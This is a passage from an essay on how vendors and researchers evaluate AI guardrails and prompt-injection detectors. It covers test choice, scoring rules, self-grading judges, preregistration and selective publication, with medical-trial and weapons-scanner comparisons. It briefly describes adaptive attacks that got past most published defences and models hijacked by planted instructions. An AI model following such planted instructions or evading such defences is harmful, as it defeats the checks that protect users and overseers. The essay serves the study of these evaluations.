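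Some of these drops in accuracy have little to do with novelty. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through will lose accuracy on the new set even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. Across the whole test, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B cleared 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. At those rates, its accuracy would be 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones, which accounts for 24 of the 26 points it lost.

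Qwen3Guard did perform worse on the new prompts. It classified only 33.8% of them correctly, so it can have caught at most 36% of the harmful ones, compared with about 90% in the public collections. Its training data may have included the public prompts, though Young could not prove this. The new prompts may also be harder because their purpose is less explicit. Young wrote them and acknowledges a possible bias towards attacks that seemed likely to succeed.

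Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's examples of disguised harmful intent include a new prompt about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). A company that trains its staff in security would want a guardrail to let that question through. Young tested only other organisations' guardrails, yet the choice of prompts still strongly affected which one came first.

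A fixed list of prompts, old or new, also doesn't test a defence against attackers who adapt to it. In 2025 researchers re-tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them by adapting their attacks to each one.

### Competitors on the builder's test

A builder that compares its tool with others also chooses the test. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) present a small guardrail from the Brazilian company Quickium that runs on an ordinary processor. They tested it on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the company and on 200 from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark of harmful and harmless requests. GuardNet's F1 was 0.92 on the company's prompts and 0.714 on the public ones. Half of the public prompts are harmful, so a program that blocked every prompt would score 0.667 on them, not far below GuardNet's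 0.714.

ProtectAI's detector, one of the competitors, scored a perfect 1.000 on the company's prompts and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors. Neves and colleagues conclude that it had memorised published attacks and failed to generalise. A simpler explanation is that ProtectAI built it to detect prompt injection, so it ignored the JBB-Behaviors prompts as intended, because they are plain requests with no planted instructions.

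The zero for ProtectAI's detector is also hard to reconcile with the stated method. Neves and colleagues say they tried a range of thresholds and report the best F1 for each tool. At a low enough threshold any detector flags everything, which would have given ProtectAI's detector an F1 of 0.667. They presumably ran it at a fixed setting, which would have put it at a disadvantage.

Neves and colleagues acknowledge that two general-purpose language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, beat GuardNet on JBB-Behaviors, and that 50 prompts are too few for claims of statistical significance. But they attribute the competitor's win on the company's own prompts to overlap with public data, while treating its loss on JBB-Behaviors as the true measure of its ability.

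Other vendors publish whole league tables. On PINT, a benchmark run by Lakera (2024), the company's own guardrail, Lakera Guard, scored highest with 98.1%, followed by Amazon's guardrail with 92.8% and ProtectAI's detector with 91.6%. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield scored 84.3%. Alice (2025) compared six detectors on more than 28,000 prompts and found that its own had the highest F1. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* ranks the company's product, Gate AI, ahead of Lakera Guard. As with the antipsychotics, each sponsor's product wins the sponsor's own comparison. All three tables could still be accurate, because they use different prompts.

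Another weakness of Constellation Network's chart is that it averages each product's scores over whichever benchmarks have published results for it, so neighbouring points may come from different tests. The company's accompanying paper, *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), is more careful. Goehausen and Sousa criticise evaluations that tune the threshold separately for each dataset or do not disclose it, and they score their own detector on 16 public benchmarks.

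Lakera has a good argument for writing its own test. In *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT*, a webinar announcement, the company says developers have tuned their tools to the public benchmarks until the scores mean little. Lakera therefore keeps PINT's 3,007 prompts private, promises never to train Lakera Guard directly on them, and sets the share of malicious prompts close to what it sees in real use. But some of the attacks come from Lakera's own database. Such a database holds attacks the company has noticed, and the company's product is more likely to catch those than attacks the company has missed.

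A builder can instead use a test that someone else wrote. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's guardrails took the top places, with scores of 85–86%. IBM had an interest in announcing this result, but it had not picked the test cases.

### The Edinburgh comparison

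Palit and Woods (2025), two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, set out in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* to survey the whole guardrail market, which no vendor had an interest in doing. In the summer of 2024 they searched the web, code repositories, forums and conference programmes, and found 13 guardrails, nine closed-source and four open-source.

Palit and Woods could evaluate only seven tools. Anyone can download an open-source tool, but they had to ask vendors for trial access to the closed ones, and most did not respond. They say they tested four of the nine closed tools, but their results cover only three: Lakera Guard, Calypso AI Moderator and Azure Prompt Shield. They credit Lakera with giving free access to its product. A vendor that expected to do badly could ignore the request, so the seven may not represent the rest of the market.

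Palit and Woods wrote their test around four imaginary applications: a French translator, a personal finance assistant, a program that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. The test had 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 harmless. They wrote nearly all the harmless prompts and some of the malicious ones by hand, and produced the rest with three publicly available programs. For comparison, they asked an ordinary chatbot, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, to label each prompt as malicious or not.

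LLM Guard, an open-source tool from ProtectAI, missed 1.7% of the malicious prompts from one program and 88.1% of those from another. Palit and Woods warn that the breakdowns by prompt source have low statistical power, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. A vendor could have tested with either program in good faith and advertised the result.

Another choice was whether to put the application's own instructions in front of each prompt, as a guardrail might see it in use. LLM Guard was more accurate than Lakera Guard without the instructions (67.0% to 60.8%) but less accurate with them (58.0% to 74.6%). With the instructions, Lakera Guard's recall rose from 0.501 to 0.709, and LLM Guard's false positive rate rose from 12.3% to 36.3%.

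A table showing only accuracy would also have left out the worst problems of Rebuff, another ProtectAI tool. Without the instructions, Rebuff was the most accurate of the seven at 71.4%, but it wrongly flagged 68% of harmless prompts and took 29 seconds per prompt. With the instructions, it took several minutes per prompt, and Palit and Woods could not finish the test.

Palit and Woods then ran all seven tools on a public dataset from the company Deepset, with 263 malicious prompts and 399 harmless ones. Every tool was more accurate on this dataset. They suggest that its attacks are simpler, and that many of the tools may have been trained on it. Part of the improvement also comes from the dataset's smaller share of malicious prompts. LLM Guard's accuracy rose from 67% to 76%, but it caught only 41% of the attacks, down from 60%. With its error rates on the Edinburgh prompts, it would have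 scored 77% on Deepset's mix, so the mix accounts for the entire gain. Lakera Guard would also have scored 77% by the same calculation, but it scored 87.9%, so the public prompts were easier for it.

The harmless prompts matter as much as the attacks. Lakera advertises a false positive rate of 0.16% for Lakera Guard. Palit and Woods measured 0.7% on Deepset's prompts, 5.7% on their own, and 14% on their own with the application's instructions added. These figures are compatible because Palit and Woods designed 30 of their harmless prompts to resemble attacks, and a test made of ordinary conversation would contain few like that.

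### How the mix of prompts reverses a ranking

On the 500 Edinburgh prompts, the plain chatbot was 84.8% accurate, well ahead of every specialised tool. It caught 356 of the 379 malicious prompts (a recall of 0.939) and wrongly flagged 53 of the 121 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 0.438). Lakera Guard was 60.8% accurate. It caught 190 malicious prompts (0.501) and wrongly flagged 7 harmless ones (0.057).

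Palit and Woods point out that their mix is the reverse of real traffic, where the vast majority of prompts are harmless. They give no figure for the real share, but anyone can work out the accuracy for a given one. If *p* is the share of prompts that are malicious,

accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false positive rate).

The table applies this to the Edinburgh mix and to traffic in which 1% of prompts are malicious. It also includes two hypothetical programs, one that blocks every prompt and one that blocks none.

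| | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy if 75.8% malicious | Accuracy if 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.939 | 0.438 | 84.8% | 56.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 0.501 | 0.057 | 60.8% | 93.9% |
| Blocks everything | 1 | 1 | 75.8% | 1.0% |
| Blocks nothing | 0 | 0 | 24.2% | 99.0% |

The ranking reverses between the two accuracy columns, although neither tool has changed. The chatbot looks better when more than about 46.5% of prompts are malicious, and Lakera Guard looks better when fewer are. The vendor of an oversensitive tool therefore gains from a test with many attacks, while the vendor of a lenient one gains from a test with few.

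Accuracy means little when attacks make up a very large or very small share of the test. On the Edinburgh mix, an imaginary program that blocked everything would have been more accurate than all seven specialised tools. If only 1% of the inputs are attacks, both the chatbot and Lakera Guard are less accurate than a program that blocks nothing.

Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts, so a customer who has both rates can redo the calculation for its own traffic. In 10,000 prompts that include 100 attacks, the chatbot would catch about 94 attacks and block about 4,340 harmless prompts. Lakera Guard would catch about 50 and block about 560. The customer would have to decide whether stopping 44 more attacks is worth blocking nearly 3,800 more harmless prompts. For most public chatbots it would not be, but it might be for a bank whose system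 can move money. The calculation also assumes that the customer's prompts resemble the test's. If its harmless prompts look less like attacks than Edinburgh's did, Lakera Guard would block fewer of them. The chatbot might not improve much, since it wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless prompts in Deepset's collection.

Even these two rates can miss something a customer cares about. *SecFid* compares defences that change how a language model treats planted instructions instead of blocking the prompt. It measures how often each defence prevented hijacking in 574 cases where planted instructions had hijacked an undefended model. Two of the defences, SecAlign and Defensive Tokens, were 99.3% and 98.1% secure. But a model counts as secure whether it processes the planted text as ordinary content or leaves it out of the task altogether. SecAlign left it out in 37% of cases and Defensive Tokens in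 60%. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts would want to know which passages the summary had skipped, and it could not learn this from the security score.

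## Scoring the results, and fixing the rules in advance

Two people can run the same guardrail on the same prompts and report different scores. After choosing the test, a builder still decides what counts as a failure, which runs to discard, who or what grades the answers, and where to set the threshold. Most of these decisions have more than one defensible option, so a builder that makes them after seeing the results can drift, without noticing, towards the ones that improve its score.

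*Safety Under Scaffolding* measures how much such decisions can matter. David Gringras, a physician, wrote it alone during a public health degree at Harvard and revised it in October 2026. He tested whether language models stay as safe inside a scaffold, which is software that passes a question through several calls to the model. He gave six models 2,617 test cases, with no scaffold and with three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored answers. His four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals (turning down harmful requests but not harmless ones).

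### How scoring choices change a result

Even multiple-choice tests need a rule for identifying the model's answer. Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, so a program that records the first option mentioned may record one that isn't the model's final answer. Gringras used the last valid option instead, which raised Llama 4's measured accuracy on the bias questions from 76.7% to 93.0%.

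Some answers contain no readable choice. One of the scaffolds, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part and then combines the answers. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers were unreadable. Its safety rate was 69.8% with those answers counted as unsafe and 74.0% with them left out. Another scaffold made Gemini 3 Pro either 1.6 points less safe or 0.6 points safer, depending on how unreadable answers were scored. An unreadable answer is a failure for a customer, but it is not evidence that the model is biased or dishonest.

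Gringras discarded 2,696 records. An outdated version of Gemini had produced 2,000 of them, 66 had the wrong prompt attached, 625 were empty and the judge could not score the other five. These are good reasons, and he had filed exclusion rules in advance. But a guardrail vendor should be slower to discard a run that crashed or timed out, because in live use the same failure might let a prompt reach the model unscreened.

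Question format mattered more than two of the three scaffolds did. In a side experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 4.8 points safer on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus did best in open-ended form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2). A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key and a language model graded the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect both the format and the grader.

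Refusals are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers. An earlier version of the paper detected them by searching for key phrases, although Gringras had preregistered a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge, which the revised version uses. The two methods agreed weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it detected leaks of information in the scaffolds' intermediate steps in 39.3% of 407 cases, while the model judge found them in 4.4%. Keyword scoring tended to count long-winded reasoning as partial compliance.

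The model judge is not a gold standard either. When GPT-5.2 re-scored about 50 answers from each benchmark, its agreement with the official scores (kappa) was above 0.9 for bias and truthfulness but 0.49 for refusals. Gringras says that a blinded human re-score would be a stronger check.

The same measurement can support different findings depending on the threshold. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as negligible. By that standard, two scaffolds made no practical difference: each lowered safety by an estimated 0.8 points, with 90% confidence intervals extending to losses of 1.2 and 1.4 points. Neither would have passed with a margin of 1 point. If a builder tries many blocking thresholds for its guardrail on the test cases and reports the best one, it has tuned the guardrail on those cases, so the test is no longer held out.

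Gringras listed 29 of these choices in his plan and repeated his main analysis under 18 combinations of three of them. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18. The result was much less stable for a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. The main analysis showed a small but significant loss of safety, yet 74.2% of a wider set of combinations showed a significant gain. Someone who wanted to sell that scaffold could have published an analysis showing a gain without altering any answers.

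A builder who runs many analyses can find an apparent advantage by chance alone. If a tool has no real advantage and each analysis has a 5% risk of showing one, the risk that at least one of 18 independent analyses does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true risk is lower, but still above 5%.

Bugs can distort results as much as biased choices. In another side experiment, Gringras's scoring program searched for a standalone capital letter and counted the pronoun "I" as an answer. The gap between two commercial agent frameworks was 48 points with the bug and 15 after he fixed it. Repeating the analysis in different ways had not exposed the bug. He found it by reading the raw answers, which a builder has less reason to do when the score is flattering.

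### A tested model that helped build the test

Gringras wrote most of his testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. He may have settled on prompt wordings, retry rules and ways of reading answers that happened to suit Opus. A small lab runs the same risk when it uses one model to write its guardrail, its test prompts and its scoring code.

Apart from preregistration, Gringras used three safeguards. He ran all models through the same code, with no model-specific prompts or scoring. A program blinded the judge by removing traces of the scaffold and anything that identified the model from each answer. He also repeated the analysis without Opus's answers. Map-reduce still lowered safety, by 5.6 points instead of 7.3, but the small losses under the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant.

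Leaving out Opus's answers removes its scores but not its influence on the code that scored the other five models. Gringras rates this remaining risk as medium. He points out that Opus lost 15.5 points under map-reduce, whereas software that simply favoured Opus should have helped it everywhere. This is a reasonable argument against a large, uniform bias, but it doesn't rule out a small one that affects only some tasks. Opus also did some of the checks on the open-ended scoring, and it could see the labels while doing them.

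He therefore treats Opus's apparent robustness under the milder scaffolds as a hypothesis and asks an independent team to replicate the study with software built using a different model. A cheaper step for a small lab is to write the scoring rules with a model that is neither under test nor part of the product.

### Judges that favour their own family

Language models now do much of the grading that people or keyword lists once did, and many of them favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) had several models judge pairs of answers on the same benchmark and compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with those of the other judges. The differences ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than the other judges did. A builder therefore cannot assume that self-grading always inflates a score, or correct for it with a standard adjustment.

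A judge may also score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing the judge's scores with "gold judgments", which stand in for the true quality of each answer. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8.0 and a rival's 7.0, and the gold judgment of its own answers is 7.6. The raw gap is 1.0, but the judge inflated its own score by only 0.4. Gold judgments cost money, and a builder that supplies them brings its own interest back into the scoring.

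Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies judges that never grade their own output but do grade other models from their family, such as those from the same developer. It cites recent work in which judges favoured their own family even when grading against a fixed list of criteria, and other work in which they favoured any model that behaved like them. This matters for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, where Gemini 3 Flash graded the refusals of Gemini 3 Pro as well as those of the other models. Leaving out Opus does not remove any preference Flash may have for Pro.

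Opus, as the second judge, disagreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 4.6% of other models' answers. The published counts imply that it disagreed on 8.4% of Opus's own answers (55 of 653). Opus may have been lenient with itself or its answers may have been harder to grade, and the counts don't show which.

Blinding the judge to who wrote each answer helps with part of this problem. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge that an answer is its own, or another model's, biases the verdict in both directions, so a builder should remove such labels. But a judge can still respond to a familiar style. *UDA* reports that large models tended to favour their own answers when these were anonymous, and less so when the models' real names were visible.

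A small lab can avoid most of these problems by using test cases with a fixed right answer. A guardrail either blocks a prompt or lets it through, so a program can count the results once someone has labelled the prompts. The judge's biases matter when a model writes the labels or decides whether an attack succeeded. In that case, the lab can choose a judge from a model family that played no part in the product. It can also have a random sample re-graded by someone who doesn't know which tool produced each result.

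### Evidence from trial registration

Preregistration is meant to settle these choices before anyone has seen the results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence for it. The paper examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so almost half might have reported a success if researchers could have chosen the main outcome afterwards.

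Registration may not explain the fall, because other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the share of trials using a placebo hardly moved, from 60% to 64%, so tougher comparisons probably don't explain it. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of its trials. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause. The trials' start dates raise a further doubt, because 12 of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry. Researchers could have registered those trials before publishing the results, but not before starting them.

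Comparisons of trials from the same period show a much smaller difference. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 trials published in a single month. Of the unregistered trials, 60.9% were positive, compared with 52.1% of the registered ones. After adjustment for funding, size and other features, the risk ratio for a positive result in registered trials was 0.87 (0.78 to 0.98). The ratio was almost the same for trials registered in advance (0.87) and those registered late (0.88). Late registration can't stop researchers from choosing an outcome after seeing the data, so part of the difference may come from the kind of researcher who registers at all.

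Odutayo and colleagues found no association among industry-funded trials (1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.36), the group closest to a vendor's self-evaluation, although the interval is consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, compared trials with and without advance registration within the same meta-analysis, which keeps the treatment roughly constant. Those without it tended to show larger benefits (ratio of odds ratios 0.81), though the confidence interval (0.65 to 1.02) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Together, these studies suggest that registration reduces exaggeration somewhat, but they don't suggest that it alone could cut successes from 57% to 8%.

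### Journals that decide before the results exist

A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Referees review the plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish whatever they find. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval. They also have much less reason to adjust the analysis, because publication doesn't depend on the results.

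Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper held up in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. But registered reports may test less likely hypotheses, because researchers choose the format themselves and a promise of publication is most valuable to those who expect a negative result. Scheel and colleagues consider reduced bias a plausible but unproven factor in the difference.

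An early trial of the format in one journal partly answers this objection. *Registered reports* counted significant results in papers that included tests of extrasensory perception and of moving objects by thought. Significant results made up 28.4% of tests in ordinary papers and 8.4% in registered reports, and differences in topic did not explain the gap. If no effect exists, about 5% of tests should reach significance by chance, and the registered reports came much closer to that figure.

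### Preregistering a test that takes minutes

A clinical trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and patients, so a researcher who registers late leaves evidence of it. Many still register late. Of the 225 registered trials that Dechartres and colleagues found, 142 (63%) were registered after they began. A builder can run a guardrail test in a few minutes, file a plan that suits the result and run the test again the same afternoon. The registry's date stamp shows when the plan arrived, but not whether the results already existed. The test cases in a public benchmark have often been online for years.

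Gringras discloses a mild form of this. He ran a pilot on about 5% of the cases, discarded the data and says it shaped none of his hypotheses. But small exploratory tests informed the hypotheses in his second preregistration. That plan called for fresh questions, but all 600 he used also appear in his main dataset. He reports the second study's results as descriptive only.

A small lab can avoid the timing problem by testing on cases that don't exist when it files the plan. It could freeze the guardrail, file its exact version, threshold and scoring code, and then test it on attacks that other people publish over the following month. A customer or a rival could instead write the cases and hand them over after the filing date. Either way, outsiders have evidence of the order of events that doesn't depend on the builder's word. The drawback is the small number of cases. With 50 new attacks,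 a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points. If the lab has to use an old benchmark, it can at least state in the plan how many times it has already run that benchmark, though nobody can check whether it left any runs out.

Filing a plan also achieves little if nobody compares it with the paper. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 early preregistered studies and found that 24 (89%) had departed from the plan in at least one way without fully disclosing it. The changes most often concerned sample size, exclusions and analysis, which are the choices preregistration is supposed to fix in advance. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of a small sample of papers had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. All of these papers had gone through journals, whereas a vendor's product page has no editor who might ask to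 see the plan.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is unusually open about departures from its plan. A table sets nine points of the plan beside what Gringras did, including a sixth model he added and an output limit he set too low by mistake. Any lab can publish a similar table. It can also file the scoring program instead of a description, since a later change to code is easier to spot than a change in a paragraph's meaning. Before publication, it can ask a named outsider to compare the plan with the results and publish a short note, which takes much less work than repeating the test.

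A plan made in advance can also lock in a mistake. Gringras preregistered a set of questions as a measure of sycophancy and later realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI. He replaced them through a dated addendum and kept the originals as a control. A lab that finds such an error can publish both the original and corrected scores and explain the change. If it publishes only the corrected score, readers cannot tell whether the lab changed the rules to correct an error or to get a better result.

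Registered reports would deal with most of these failures, but a vendor that updates its guardrail every few weeks can't wait for referees. A prospective customer could do part of the editor's job by agreeing on the cases, threshold and scoring rules with the vendor before the test, on condition that the vendor publishes the result whatever it is. The customer wants to know whether the tool works, so it has a reason to read the plan and object if the vendor departs from it.

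## Choosing what to publish and how to word it

After scoring a test, the builder still decides whether to publish the result, how much of it to publish and how to word it. Preregistration constrains only tests the builder has announced. If the builder never mentions a test, outsiders don't know to ask for the result and have no plan to compare it with.

### How private retries weaken a pass

Suppose that 30% of guardrails work, and that a test passes 90% of those that work and 10% of those that don't. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a guardrail works, given that it passed:

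P(works | pass) = P(pass | works) × P(works) ÷ [P(pass | works) × P(works) + P(pass | doesn't work) × P(doesn't work)]

The numerator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the denominator is 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Dividing the two shows that one reported pass should raise a customer's belief from 30% to 79%.

Suppose the builder runs five independent tests in private and reports only the best result. It can report a pass unless all five tests fail. A working guardrail fails all five with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, so its builder can almost always report a pass. A guardrail that doesn't work fails all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, which leaves a 41% chance of at least one pass. After a reported pass, the belief that the guardrail works is therefore 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.41 × 0.7), or 51%. With ten private tests, a guardrail that doesn't work has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of at least one pass, and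 the belief falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.756, or 40%.

| Private tests | Chance of a pass to report if the guardrail works | Chance if it doesn't | Probability that it works, given a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 69% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | 51% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 88% | 33% |

A customer who doesn't know about the retries will still believe 79%, and the published result may be perfectly genuine.

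The customer would have learned a great deal from the unpublished failures. In this example, each pass multiplies the odds that the guardrail works by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. If the builder published one pass and four failures, the customer's belief that the guardrail works should drop to 0.06%. Three passes and two failures would justify 79%, the same as one pass from one test, and four passes and one failure would justify 99.7%. A builder with a good tool therefore loses little by listing the tool's failures.

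In practice, retries are seldom independent. Rerunning a guardrail on the same prompts mostly gives the same answers, so five such runs distort the result less than the table suggests. The problem returns when each run uses fresh prompts. If a guardrail catches 80% of attacks in the long run, its measured recall on 50 new attacks will typically vary by about 6 points either way. The best of ten such measurements will average about 89%, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

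### When silence counts as bad news

In economic theory, letting vendors choose whether to publish their test results should not matter much. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose customers know that every vendor has a test score between 0 and 100, that scores are evenly spread, and that nobody can fake one. If no vendor publishes, customers assume 50 for each of them, so every vendor above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then assume that the remaining vendors average 25, which gives a vendor with 40 a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every vendor except the worst has a reason to publish, and customers can assume that a vendor that doesn't publish has the lowest possible score.

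The argument holds only if customers know that a score exists. If they know that the builder of the guardrail in the earlier example ran one test and published nothing, they can infer that the guardrail failed, and their belief that it is good falls from 30% to 0.03 ÷ 0.66, or about 5%. But if they think there was only a 20% chance that the builder ran any test, silence is nearly as likely from a good tool (82%) as from a bad one (98%), and their belief falls only to 26%. A small lab that publishes nothing may have hidden a failure or may have run out of money before testing.

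*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) models a seller in this position, who designs a test that yields evidence only some of the time and can pretend that it yielded none. When evidence is unlikely to turn up, the seller does best with a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above some threshold. A bare "passed" badge therefore suits a seller who can plausibly claim to have no evidence.

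Secrecy can also hurt the builder. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, considers a biased researcher whose readers cannot see how much research he did. Because they expect some results to be missing, he must do more research than if they could watch, and he ends up publishing all of it and being worse off. Henry also shows that the extra research can benefit society, in which case a rule that forces researchers to publish everything could do harm. A lab that had to publish every failure, for instance, might test less. In other cases Henry identifies, the researcher withholds evidence and such a rule looks better. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, likewise finds conditions under which hidden testing benefits both the tester and the person deciding about a product.

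*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) gives an example that quantifies the loss from this secrecy. Translated to guardrails, the example starts with customers who are 25% sure that a tool works. The vendor earns nothing while their belief is below 40%, one unit if it is at least 40% but below 80%, and three units if it is 80% or higher. If customers could watch the testing, the vendor would choose a test in which a good result leaves them exactly 80% sure. Because their beliefs must average 25% across the possible results, a good result would occur 25 ÷ 80, or 31%, of the time, and the vendor would earn 0.94 units on average.

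The vendor itself gains from making claims that are harder to fake. If it tests in private, it could quietly use an easier test, get good results more often and make the same announcement. Suppose the announcement can prove only that the tool has at least a 50% chance of working. Customers will then assume exactly 50%. The vendor gets a good result half the time and earns one unit when it does, an average of 0.5. If it could instead make a claim that is possible only when the tool has at least a 90% chance of working, it would earn three units 28% of the time, an average of 0.83.

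Experiments suggest that many people think less about what a seller might be hiding than these models assume. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) found that some participants partly ignored that the evidence they saw had been selected. Choosing which evidence to show often distorted communication more than withholding it did. In another experiment, *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing evaluators departed significantly from the theory, and those playing researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. A builder that shows only four good benchmark results out of ten can therefore expect at least some customers to take the four at face value.

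### Unpublished trials and private model variants

An outsider can measure selective publication only with a complete list of the tests. The US Food and Drug Administration has such a list for medicines, because companies must register trials with it if they want to use them to support approval. In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had reviewed drugs for the agency, and his colleagues used its files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published as negative.

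A doctor who read the journals would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%. The true figure was 38 out of 74, or 51%. The published effects were on average 32% larger than those in the agency's files. Turner's team could not tell how often companies had held trials back and how often journals had rejected them. Oostrom's comparison of drug trials, which attributes most of the sponsors' advantage to unpublished results, is consistent with these findings. The 11 recast trials are a different problem from the 22 missing ones, because they were published and still did not tell readers what had happened.

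The best-known case in AI involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Meta tested 27 versions privately before it released Llama 4.

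In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of direct comparisons. The team also entered private variants on the real site and found that picking the best score gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so. The ranking method assumes that the scores are an unbiased sample, but they are biased if developers withdraw the bad ones.

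The site's operators replied that any developer could submit more models, so those who submitted fewer were not treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. The second point has some merit, because a developer who tries ten versions and releases the best may well release a better model. But a fresh test of the chosen version would show how much of its lead was real. The first point concerns fairness between developers. If all of them picked the best of 27 scores, the ranking might be fair, but every score would still be too high.

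### Evolv's two reports

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company that makes weapons scanners, is much larger than most guardrail vendors. Public records and legal documents show how a favourable report on its scanner, Evolv Express, came about. The scanner uses sensors and AI to tell weapons from phones and keys, so people can walk through without emptying their pockets. Like a guardrail, it has a sensitivity setting that trades missed threats against false alarms. Evolv's chief executive said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

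That year the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, Evolv released a 25-page report in 2022, in which the scanner did relatively well, and withheld a 52-page version. The longer version put the detection rate for knives at 58% and recorded that the scanner had twice missed very small handguns.

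BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that the public version gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. The private version gave it 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, after it missed 42% of them in 24 walk-throughs, implying 10 misses and 14 detections. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 39% and 76%, but even 76% would be well short of detecting "all" large knives.

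IPVM, a research firm that analyses security equipment, showed how the public score was averaged. The full report had eight scores for detecting different iron-based objects, which the public report merged into a single 2.7. A score of 1.3 among seven perfect ones would still average 2.8, so averaging can nearly hide a serious failure. The overall score gave equal weight to items such as whether staff could see the settings and whether a tablet showed a red icon when it lost its connection, and the scanner got full marks for both.

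The test criteria also helped Evolv. NCS4's standard for knives set no detection rate for the scanner to reach, and the exercise left out laptops, umbrellas and other large harmless objects known to set off false alarms. A draft said that such objects "will" produce false alerts, but an Evolv vice-president changed this to "may".

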